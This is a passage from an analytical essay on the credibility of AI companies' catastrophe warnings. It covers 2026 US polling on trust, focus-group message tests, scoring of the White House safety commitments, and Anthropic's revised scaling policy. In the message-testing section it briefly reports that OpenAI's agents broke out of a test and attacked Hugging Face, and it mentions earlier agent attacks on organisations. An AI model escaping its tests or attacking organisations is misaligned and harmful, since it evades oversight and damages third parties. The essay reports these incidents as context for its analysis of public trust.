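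That exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but a weaker one to Karpf, because a company would lose the exemption just when it became a serious competitor to Anthropic. Still, a rule can be good even if it helps the company that proposes it. A law requiring seat belts helps a carmaker that already installs them, but it also saves lives. Anthropic could show more about its motives by supporting rules that would be expensive for it. Karpf mentions one candidate, stronger action by the Federal Trade Commission to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

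The timing of the September warnings gave critics another reason to be suspicious. ABC News reported that the companies had political goals ahead of the midterm elections and needed new capital before selling shares to the public. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, which makes it less likely that the share sale prompted the position. The sale could still have affected when and how forcefully Anthropic restated it.

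### Whether the belief came before the business

Alexander's strongest evidence against a purely strategic explanation is that Amodei was worried about AI years before he had an AI company to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he discussed the danger of superintelligence in a long debate about strategy. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he feared that competing developers would neglect safety and hoped they could cooperate instead.

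This history is good evidence that the concern is sincere, but weaker evidence that each later statement is sincere. A person can hold a belief for thirteen years and still choose when to publicise it, which parts to stress and which remedies to recommend.

People within a company can also have different motives. According to a *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, Page Hedley, a policy adviser Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017, suggested that AI laboratories might form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. If that is right, it would have been hard to say whether "OpenAI" was sincere, because the people running it wanted different things.

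Alexander also points to people who give similar warnings without a company to promote. In Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning, also turned to activism in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

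The views of Hinton and the survey respondents are better evidence about the danger than about the companies' motives. A pharmaceutical company might advertise a disease only to sell a drug, even if doctors with nothing to sell confirm that the disease is real. Similarly, a listener who distrusts Anthropic can base her view of the danger on Hinton or the survey. LeCun's case is a reminder that reassurance can be self-interested too. A listener who discounts every warning from someone with a stake in AI should equally discount reassurance from people who profit from it.

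Researchers who gave up money to warn about AI have sent a costlier signal. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. As in Spence's example, giving up that much makes more sense for someone who believes in the danger than for someone who doesn't.

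Their sacrifices are evidence that they were sincere, but not that the companies were, since the companies kept building. But Coxon also spoke about his former colleagues. *Counterfeit righteousness* (Kampmark, 2026) quotes him as saying that the warnings were no "marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers privately expressed fears that they toned down for the press. If so, the public warnings understate what insiders believe, whereas warnings meant as marketing would be expected to exaggerate it. Kampmark still suspected a coordinated front, noting that Amodei's essay appeared a few days after the resignation.

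### Sincere but not disinterested

Karpf thinks Amodei's warnings are sincere, but that Amodei also has much to gain from them. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and that his concern is genuine, but argues that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay" it. He also cites as evidence the company's boast of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

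Alexander and Karpf disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander argues that the companies did not invent the danger for profit. Karpf accepts that but doubts whether the companies' leaders can judge remedies soundly under financial pressure. A listener who accepts both arguments could believe Anthropic's warning but look to others to decide which rules should follow from it.

This is another form of the knowledge bias from the 1978 experiment. A surgeon may honestly believe that a patient needs an operation, and the patient may still want a second opinion from a doctor who won't be paid to perform it. People who have staked their careers on the idea that a careful company can build AI safely may also honestly overrate their own safeguards. Proving that Anthropic is sincere would therefore help its danger claims more than its safety claims. It would rebut the accusation that the company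 invented the danger, but the company could still have misjudged its ability to control that danger.

### "Others would build it anyway"

The companies' main defence of their conduct is that staying out would leave AI to less careful developers or to authoritarian states. In September, Amodei described Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which a company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and so pushes its rivals to compete on safety. In November, he added that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so it matters who those developers are.

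This argument removes the contradiction between warning and building if rivals would build similar systems about as soon without the company, the company is more careful than they are, and its care reduces the danger by more than its participation adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the company stays out. If it joins, its safeguards and influence might lower that chance by 3 percentage points while the extra competition raises it by 2, which leaves 9 percent. If the extra competition raises it by 4 instead, the chance becomes 11 percent, and the company has increased the danger even if its worry is sincere.

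The defence also depends on the danger being real. If AI were harmless, it would matter much less whether careful people built it. So a critic who accepts the defence cannot use the company's releases as evidence that it doesn't believe its own warnings.

But while the argument justifies taking part, it doesn't justify any particular speed. A company that only wanted to keep AI from careless rivals would have to stay close to them but would have little reason to push them to go faster. It would slow down when it had a comfortable lead or when its rivals slowed down, and it would welcome rules that bound everyone, including itself. It should also be able to say in advance what evidence would make it stop.

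People who take the threat of a Chinese lead seriously can still conclude that the United States should try to negotiate before building further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It says the United States should resume only if those talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

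Some of Anthropic's conduct fits the defence. Amodei has asked for binding rules and for coordination among companies, and Anthropic delayed some of its own training in 2026. However, he also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may make it a better policy than a delay by one company, since no company would lose ground by being careful. It also makes asking for a coordinated slowdown weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about its market share could ask for one too.

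Outsiders find it hard to tell the defence from an excuse because, while rivals are racing, a sincere company and a purely commercial one would both keep building, warn that others are less careful and ask for rules that bind everyone. Their conduct would differ mainly when rivals stopped, which is rare, or when a company found a serious problem in a model that only its own staff had seen, which is usually hidden from outsiders. No one can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed. Every company can also claim to be more careful than its rivals, though these claims cannot all be true.

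If the listener accepts the defence, the company's conduct becomes weaker evidence of its sincerity. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, she comes to think that even a sincere company would rarely delay alone, and lowers her probability that it would from 0.4 to 0.15. A release on schedule now leaves her belief that the company is sincere at about 0.59 instead of 0.5. That is almost where the warning put it, so the defence has protected the company from most of the damage. But a delay now raises her belief only to about 0.69 instead of 0.86, because she no longer expects sincere companies to behave very differently from strategic ones.

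## What the public made of the warnings in 2026

By September 2026 most Americans thought AI might destroy humanity. Most also distrusted the people who run AI companies, who had been warning of catastrophe for years. The mismatch between the companies' words and their conduct may be one reason for this distrust, but people may also distrust the companies because they fear for their jobs, resent data centres or are suspicious of large institutions in general.

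### How many Americans believe the danger

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's essay. Seventeen percent considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, a total of 63 percent (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Only 22 percent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Party made little difference. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 percent of Donald Trump's, although Trump has played down such fears.

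The wording of the question affects the answers more than respondents' party does. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, held between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 percent said extinction was likely. In an earlier poll reported by Android Central, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". People can think a catastrophe improbable and still call the risk moderate, as they might with a one-in-ten chance of a house fire. *Politico*'s 63 percent is therefore best read as the share of Americans who take the danger seriously, not the share who expect it to happen.

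Many voters who took the risk of extinction seriously still gave AI little priority. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked about concern instead of probability. Thirty-eight percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35 percent were somewhat concerned. When they had to choose, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people but wanted to slow development, not stop it.

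*Politico* also asked about AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents thought these leaders genuinely believe it, while 26 percent thought they were trying to make their products look powerful or important.

This question comes closer than any other in these polls to measuring perceived hypocrisy, but it does not measure it. People who think Amodei truly fears AI would give *Politico* the same answer whether they consider him a hypocrite for building it or accept his reasons.

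### Distrust of the people who give the warnings

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3 percent of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had not much, and 45 percent had none.

Quinnipiac asked the same people about human survival and about trust in the leaders. Since 73 percent were concerned and 74 percent had little or no trust, at least 47 percent of Americans (73 + 74 − 100) shared the leaders' stated worry but distrusted them. A comparison across the two polls is rougher but suggests a similar pattern. If about half the public thought the leaders sincere and only 24 percent trusted them, at least a quarter thought them sincere but did not trust them.

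Other pollsters asked about more specific kinds of trust. The question closest to a safety claim comes from a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42 percent of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind when building models, while 33 percent thought they did. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*.

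Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over who should have power over AI, in an online survey that YouGov ran for the company between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 20 percent trusted the federal government and 43 percent trusted independent experts. The question is a demanding test of trust, because a person can think a company is honest and competent and still not want it to make these decisions for everyone else.

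On 13–15 May, CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults about AI companies' motives. It asked, "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" and respondents answered yes or no to each of four endings.

| Suggested purpose | Yes |
|---|---|
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% |
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% |

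Most people evidently saw both selfish and useful purposes. This helps explain how half the public could consider the leaders' warnings sincere while so few trusted the leaders. Learning that a company's fears are genuine gives people little reason to rely on it if they think it wants more power for itself.

### Do the leaders who warn most get the least trust?

If distrust came mainly from companies building what they warn about, executives who warn of the danger should be less trusted than those who build the same technology and play the danger down. A survey published in August by CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab is a crude test of this. It asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI.

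The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reported that more than three in four respondents distrusted Dario Amodei, who warns about AI risks more than almost any other executive. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI, was the most trusted, but only 35 percent trusted him, according to TechSpot.

The other leaders' results don't fit this pattern. Sam Altman, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, came second with 31 percent. Mark Zuckerberg, who dismissed near-term existential risk in 2024, got 29 percent. Common Dreams (2026) lists Jensen Huang, who has also played down the danger, among the executives whom more than two-thirds of respondents distrusted. Young Americans distrusted all these men, whether they had warned of the danger or played it down.

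Fame may also have affected the ranking. Nadella's 35 percent trust and at least 65 percent distrust account for all respondents, so people who had barely heard of an executive apparently had to choose a side. Many people who are familiar with Zuckerberg may not know who Amodei is, so some of the distrust of Amodei could be caution about a stranger.

In a post on X, Amodei called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that grew out of decades of scepticism toward big institutions. Polls partly support him. In Pew's February survey, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, a worse result than the companies' own. In Anthropic's survey, the most intensive AI users trusted AI companies more than the public did, but they also trusted every other institution more, so their trust may come more from temperament than from experience with the products.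 General scepticism cannot explain everything, though, since 43 percent trusted independent experts and only 15 percent trusted the companies.

### What changed after September

The warnings grew stronger in September, when Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development. If those calls had changed many minds, pollsters who then repeated questions from earlier in the year should have got different answers.

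Quinnipiac University Poll has repeated one such question since April 2025. Its March edition of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, includes the earlier answers. No single pollster provides a matching series on the speed of development. The nearest comparison uses Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a YouGov poll (2026), and a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

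| Opinion | Before September | After the September warnings |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 53%, published 30 September (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| AI is developing too fast | 63% in February 2026 (Pew Research Center), 71% in May (YouGov) | 64%, published 8 October (AP-NORC, in Fortune) |

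Neither row shows a rise. Quinnipiac's figure fell by two points, which is less than the March poll's margin of error. The figures on speed are harder to compare because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16 percent chose it, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of three opinions. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was moving too quickly. On that basis, concern was if anything lower in October, but the difference could easily come from the wording.

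The large change came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives rose by 11 points. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also shows that the share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 36 percent in May 2026. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become more negative about AI after two years of improving attitudes.

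The polls do not rule out an effect from the September warnings. A person who becomes convinced that AI could end civilisation in ten years may still expect it to help with her emails next week, so a question about day-to-day life could miss the change. The questions that bear directly on the warnings, *Politico*'s on destroying humanity and Quinnipiac's on human survival and on trust in AI leaders, have no earlier round to compare with. A steady average can also hide people moving in opposite directions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, at 46 percent. Over the same period, Democrats' confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent and Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 percent.

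The earlier polls show that the distrust predates the September warnings. Anthropic measured it in late 2025, Pew in February and CNBC in August. But the companies' leaders had been talking about extinction since 2023, and no poll here goes back far enough to show what people thought of them before that.

### Jobs, data centres and incidents

Of the other things that happened while opinion was souring, growing worry about jobs was probably the most important. In Anthropic's survey, 64 percent of people worried about AI taking jobs. This was the most common fear in every state, ahead of mental dependence on AI and misinformation. Respondents mentioned AI "going rogue" less often than they mentioned criminals, surveillance or terrorism. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, a slightly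 larger increase than in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reported that 71 percent of adults expected AI to take away jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024.

AI executives have warned about job losses, so these fears are partly connected to what the companies say. But a truck driver who expects a computer to replace him has a reason to resent AI companies even if they have all kept their word.

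Data centres are easier to separate out because the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same people twice. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers surveys of about 1,300 adults each in February–March and June–July, and 1,241 people took part in both. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

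Local anger about data centres can apparently grow without a general turn against AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who opposed a data centre in their community mostly cited electricity costs (72 percent) and water use (64 percent). Neither complaint is about extinction, though both may well hurt people's opinion of the companies. Annenberg did not ask about trust in AI companies, so it cannot show whether people who turned against data centres also turned against the executives.

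The effect of incidents on public opinion is the hardest to separate from that of the warnings. AI agents had attacked real organisations during the summer, and new details were still emerging in September. Anyone who answered *Politico*'s questions that week could have been reacting to the attacks, to the leaders' warnings or to both. Amodei also used an attack as an argument in his essay. Pollsters could have separated the two effects only if the warnings and the attacks had come months apart, or if some respondents had heard about one and not the other.

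### Testing the messages

Two groups of campaigners have tested which arguments about AI work. The research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which members of a focus group turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they hear. It tested a script in favour of safety rules on conservative and liberal men and women.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests. In the first, on 28 and 29 July, Engagious told participants that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this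 had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants in the first round had treated the future dangers as conjecture, but those in the second no longer saw them as implausible scaremongering.

Danger claims may persuade sceptics better when they rest on something that has already happened. Someone who suspects Altman's motives can discount what he says about the future, but will find it much harder to discount an attack on another company, particularly an attack that embarrassed his own.

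The test cannot prove this, because Engagious did not assign people at random to hear about the executives or about the attack. The second script also differed in other ways. For instance, it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which might have disarmed some listeners. The conservatives in the second round may also have been easier to persuade than those in the first. Engagious did not establish why conservatives rejected the argument from the executives' warnings. They may have thought the three men were hypocrites, thought they were advertising, or disliked them for unrelated reasons.

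Most participants arrived without having heard of the Hugging Face attack, which had happened weeks earlier. If so few people had noticed a major incident, broken safety commitments are unlikely to directly explain much of the public's distrust.

Trippenbach and colleagues ran a larger and more systematic test on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The researchers wanted to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition. Because people had to choose, they couldn't rate every message highly, and the researchers could use the repeated choices to measure how strong each message was relative to the others.

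Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second worst in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers, who work for organisations that campaign on AI, conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. Most people may still believe in the danger, because people can believe a warning without acting on it. Some of Jain's voters, for example, thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their main issues. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not test any of the 18 messages with different speakers, such as a chief executive and a university scientist, so their ranking is not evidence that people ignore extinction warnings because AI companies give them.

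### The missing experiment

These polls and message tests do not show whether perceived hypocrisy causes distrust. The polls measure belief in the danger and trust in the leaders at the same time, when people are also thinking about jobs, data centres and politics. To find the effect of hypocrisy, researchers would have to vary the companies' words and conduct while keeping everything else the same.

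They could do so with a randomised experiment about an invented company. All participants would read that it is large, profitable and expert in AI. Half would read that it builds and sells the most powerful AI models, and the other half that it makes only narrow tools such as weather-forecasting software. Half of each group, chosen at random, would also read that the company's chief executive has warned that the most powerful models could cause a catastrophe. Every version would end with the same safety claim, that the company's safeguards are sufficient.

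Participants would then answer separate questions about how dangerous powerful AI is, whether they believe the safety claim, whether the company is hypocritical, and how far they trust it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 came out like this:

| Company | No warning | Warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes weather-forecasting software | 4.4 | 4.9 | +0.5 |
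| Builds the most powerful models | 3.6 | 3.4 | −0.2 |

The first column would show that people distrust the builder even when it gives no warning, so hypocrisy can't explain that distrust. The last column would show the effect of the mismatch between warning and conduct. A warning raises trust in the software firm by half a point and lowers trust in the builder by a fifth of a point, so its effect is 0.7 points worse for the builder. If the warning raised trust by half a point in both rows, the builder's lower trust would come from what it makes, not from the contradiction. The false-signal account predicts only a small mismatch effect here, because the builder hides nothing.

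Participants might also distrust the builder's warning because it sounds like an advertisement. Some of them should therefore read that the company lost a large contract because of the warning. If they still lost trust in the builder, suspicion of marketing would be a poor explanation.

Researchers would need a further comparison to study safety commitments. One group would read that the builder promised to test a model before release and then skipped the tests. Another would read that the builder skipped the tests without having promised anything. Both groups would judge the same conduct and the same danger, so any difference between them would come from the promise. A third group could read that the builder skipped the tests first and made the promise afterward, to find out whether the order effects seen with consumer companies also occur with AI.

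Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose the researchers wanted to detect a mismatch effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but typical of this kind of research. With n people in each of the four main groups, the standard error of the effect is about 2/√n standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of being detected, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, so 2.8 × 2/√n = 0.2 and n = 784. The four groups would need 3,136 people in total, about 50 percent more than *Politico* surveyed, and the extra groups would require additional people.

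Even in an experiment, researchers can't control whether people who read about a mismatch between a company's warnings and its conduct see it as hypocrisy. Some participants would see no hypocrisy, and others would distrust the company because they thought it was reckless. An experiment with an invented company also leaves out the years of impressions that people have of OpenAI or Anthropic. Pollsters could reduce that problem by using real companies and having a random half of respondents read a company's own warning and a factual account of its latest release before answering the usual question about trust.

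## How far AI companies have kept their word

Polls can show that Americans distrust AI companies, but not whether the companies deserve that distrust. One way to judge is to compare what the companies promised with what they did. This is hard because many of the promises are vague and the companies hold most of the evidence.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly what the models could and could not do, and guarding the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its maker's safeguards. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set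 up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment to encourage outsiders to report flaws into two indicators: whether the company offered bounties or prizes, and whether any bug-bounty programme it already ran covered its AI systems. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

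Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vaguely worded commitments. For instance, companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how much protection would count as keeping the promise.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied even more between indicators.

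| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports uses its model is not suitable for | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Tests for every kind of risk the commitment names | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
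| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies did best on promises that required little extra effort. A company that sells a model has to describe what it can do anyway, and all 16 earned the point for belonging to a forum by joining the same government-run consortium. They scored highest, at 92 percent, on helping people tell AI-made sound and images from real ones. Half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images and so met the terms automatically, but the other half still averaged 84 percent, higher than the companies' score on any other commitment.

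The companies did worst at showing that they protected their models' weights. The average score was 17 percent, 11 companies scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) earned only two points out of three. The paper gives this average as 22.9 percent in one place, but 11 zeros and a top score of two-thirds cannot produce an average above 21 percent.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise without leaving public evidence, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail may help thieves. This explanation is less plausible for bug bounties, where the average was 34 percent and eight companies scored zero. A company has little reason to keep a bounty programme secret, because people can't claim a reward they don't know about.

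The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its word, because the researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction even when the company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms stops it from detecting child abuse material. The researchers also could not tell whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same without it.

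The scores measure how much an outsider could confirm at the end of 2024, about a year and a half after the first companies signed. People can base their beliefs only on evidence they can see, so what outsiders can confirm may matter as much for the companies' credibility as their hidden conduct.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose leaders warn most about AI, got the highest scores. They also attract some of the loudest accusations of hypocrisy, so those accusations are a poor guide to which companies keep the most promises. But the three also publish the most about safety, which raises their scores because the method relies on published documents. All three were in the first group to sign, which averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the companies that signed two months later.

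### The Seoul commitments

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The main one was to have a framework that explains how the company will manage severe risks from its most advanced models. Wang and colleagues did not score these commitments, but it is easy to check whether the frameworks exist. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, in September 2023, and that 11 others had followed by early 2026.

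This is progress, but the count doesn't measure compliance. It includes every company with a framework, whether or not it signed in Seoul, and a company can publish a framework without following it. When British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, they were complaining about missing safety information rather than the lack of a framework.

A company can also keep its promise to have a framework while making the framework less demanding. Critics accuse Anthropic of doing this in 2026.

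### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. If the safeguards were not ready, it had to pause.

Anthropic employees described the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as a firm commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast.

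The text was less firm. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, and the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version, from 2024. If another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided it admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Williams and Freund call this an escape clause and conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle.

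The rules came closest to a public test in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. In the same month it narrowed the security part of that standard, which no longer required protecting the model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the risks did not call for such protection. It may have been right, but a company that can adjust a standard as the deadline arrives is not very tightly bound by it. Outsiders could at least see the adjustment, because Anthropic lists such changes at the end of the policy.

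### What replaced the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The main reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If careful companies stopped while others carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

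In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic added that the if-then rules had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial with human participants was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic also judged that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It could have kept the promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

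Williams and Freund mention another justification for the change. Under the old rules, a company that declared its model dangerous had to pay for expensive safeguards or even stop work, which gave it a reason not to say so. A promise that carries such a penalty can therefore make companies less honest about danger.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong protection against theft by governments, for example, moved to the industry list. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must say whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but says these goals "are not hard commitments".

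An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the promise to pause. It applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- It has a clear lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead.
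- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither condition covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, though Anthropic gives such a race as its reason for changing the policy. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either condition holds, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

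By 8 July, Anthropic's policy had reached its fifth version since February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. That indicates something about its intentions, but no outsider could ever show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause.

Anthropic also changed the definition of "highly capable", which affects when the remaining promises apply. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic says it would not count AI help that only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, because the threshold is meant to detect a dramatic acceleration. This is a reasonable way to define acceleration, but someone who relied on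 the February wording would have had to notice the change.

### A broken promise or a candid correction?

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic broke its promises. He accepts that the policy always allowed revisions, and he thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it. But he objects that some people decided to work for Anthropic or support it because they believed it would stop if its safeguards fell behind, and that Anthropic benefited from that belief.

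Mowshowitz also sees a pattern. Many people had understood from Anthropic employees that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It later did, and they then heard that it had never promised not to. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says employees first gave him the frontier commitment as a reason to worry less, and that the scaling policy became the reason after Anthropic abandoned that commitment. Bloom writes that the scaling policy "too has caved".

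Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to drop it, but still wants people to hold it accountable for having made the promise. The practical reason is that a promise is useful only if a company faces consequences for breaking it. If a good excuse removes those consequences, companies will make promises freely and look for excuses later.

Williams and Freund were fairly negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would make it fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last choice because they think honesty about constraints is better than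 a commitment the company will not follow.

They approve with reservations. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing high risk in a Risk Report will not cause the scandal that breaking the old promise would have. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Because Anthropic sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact, they say it will mostly be "grading its own homework" until there is stronger external review.

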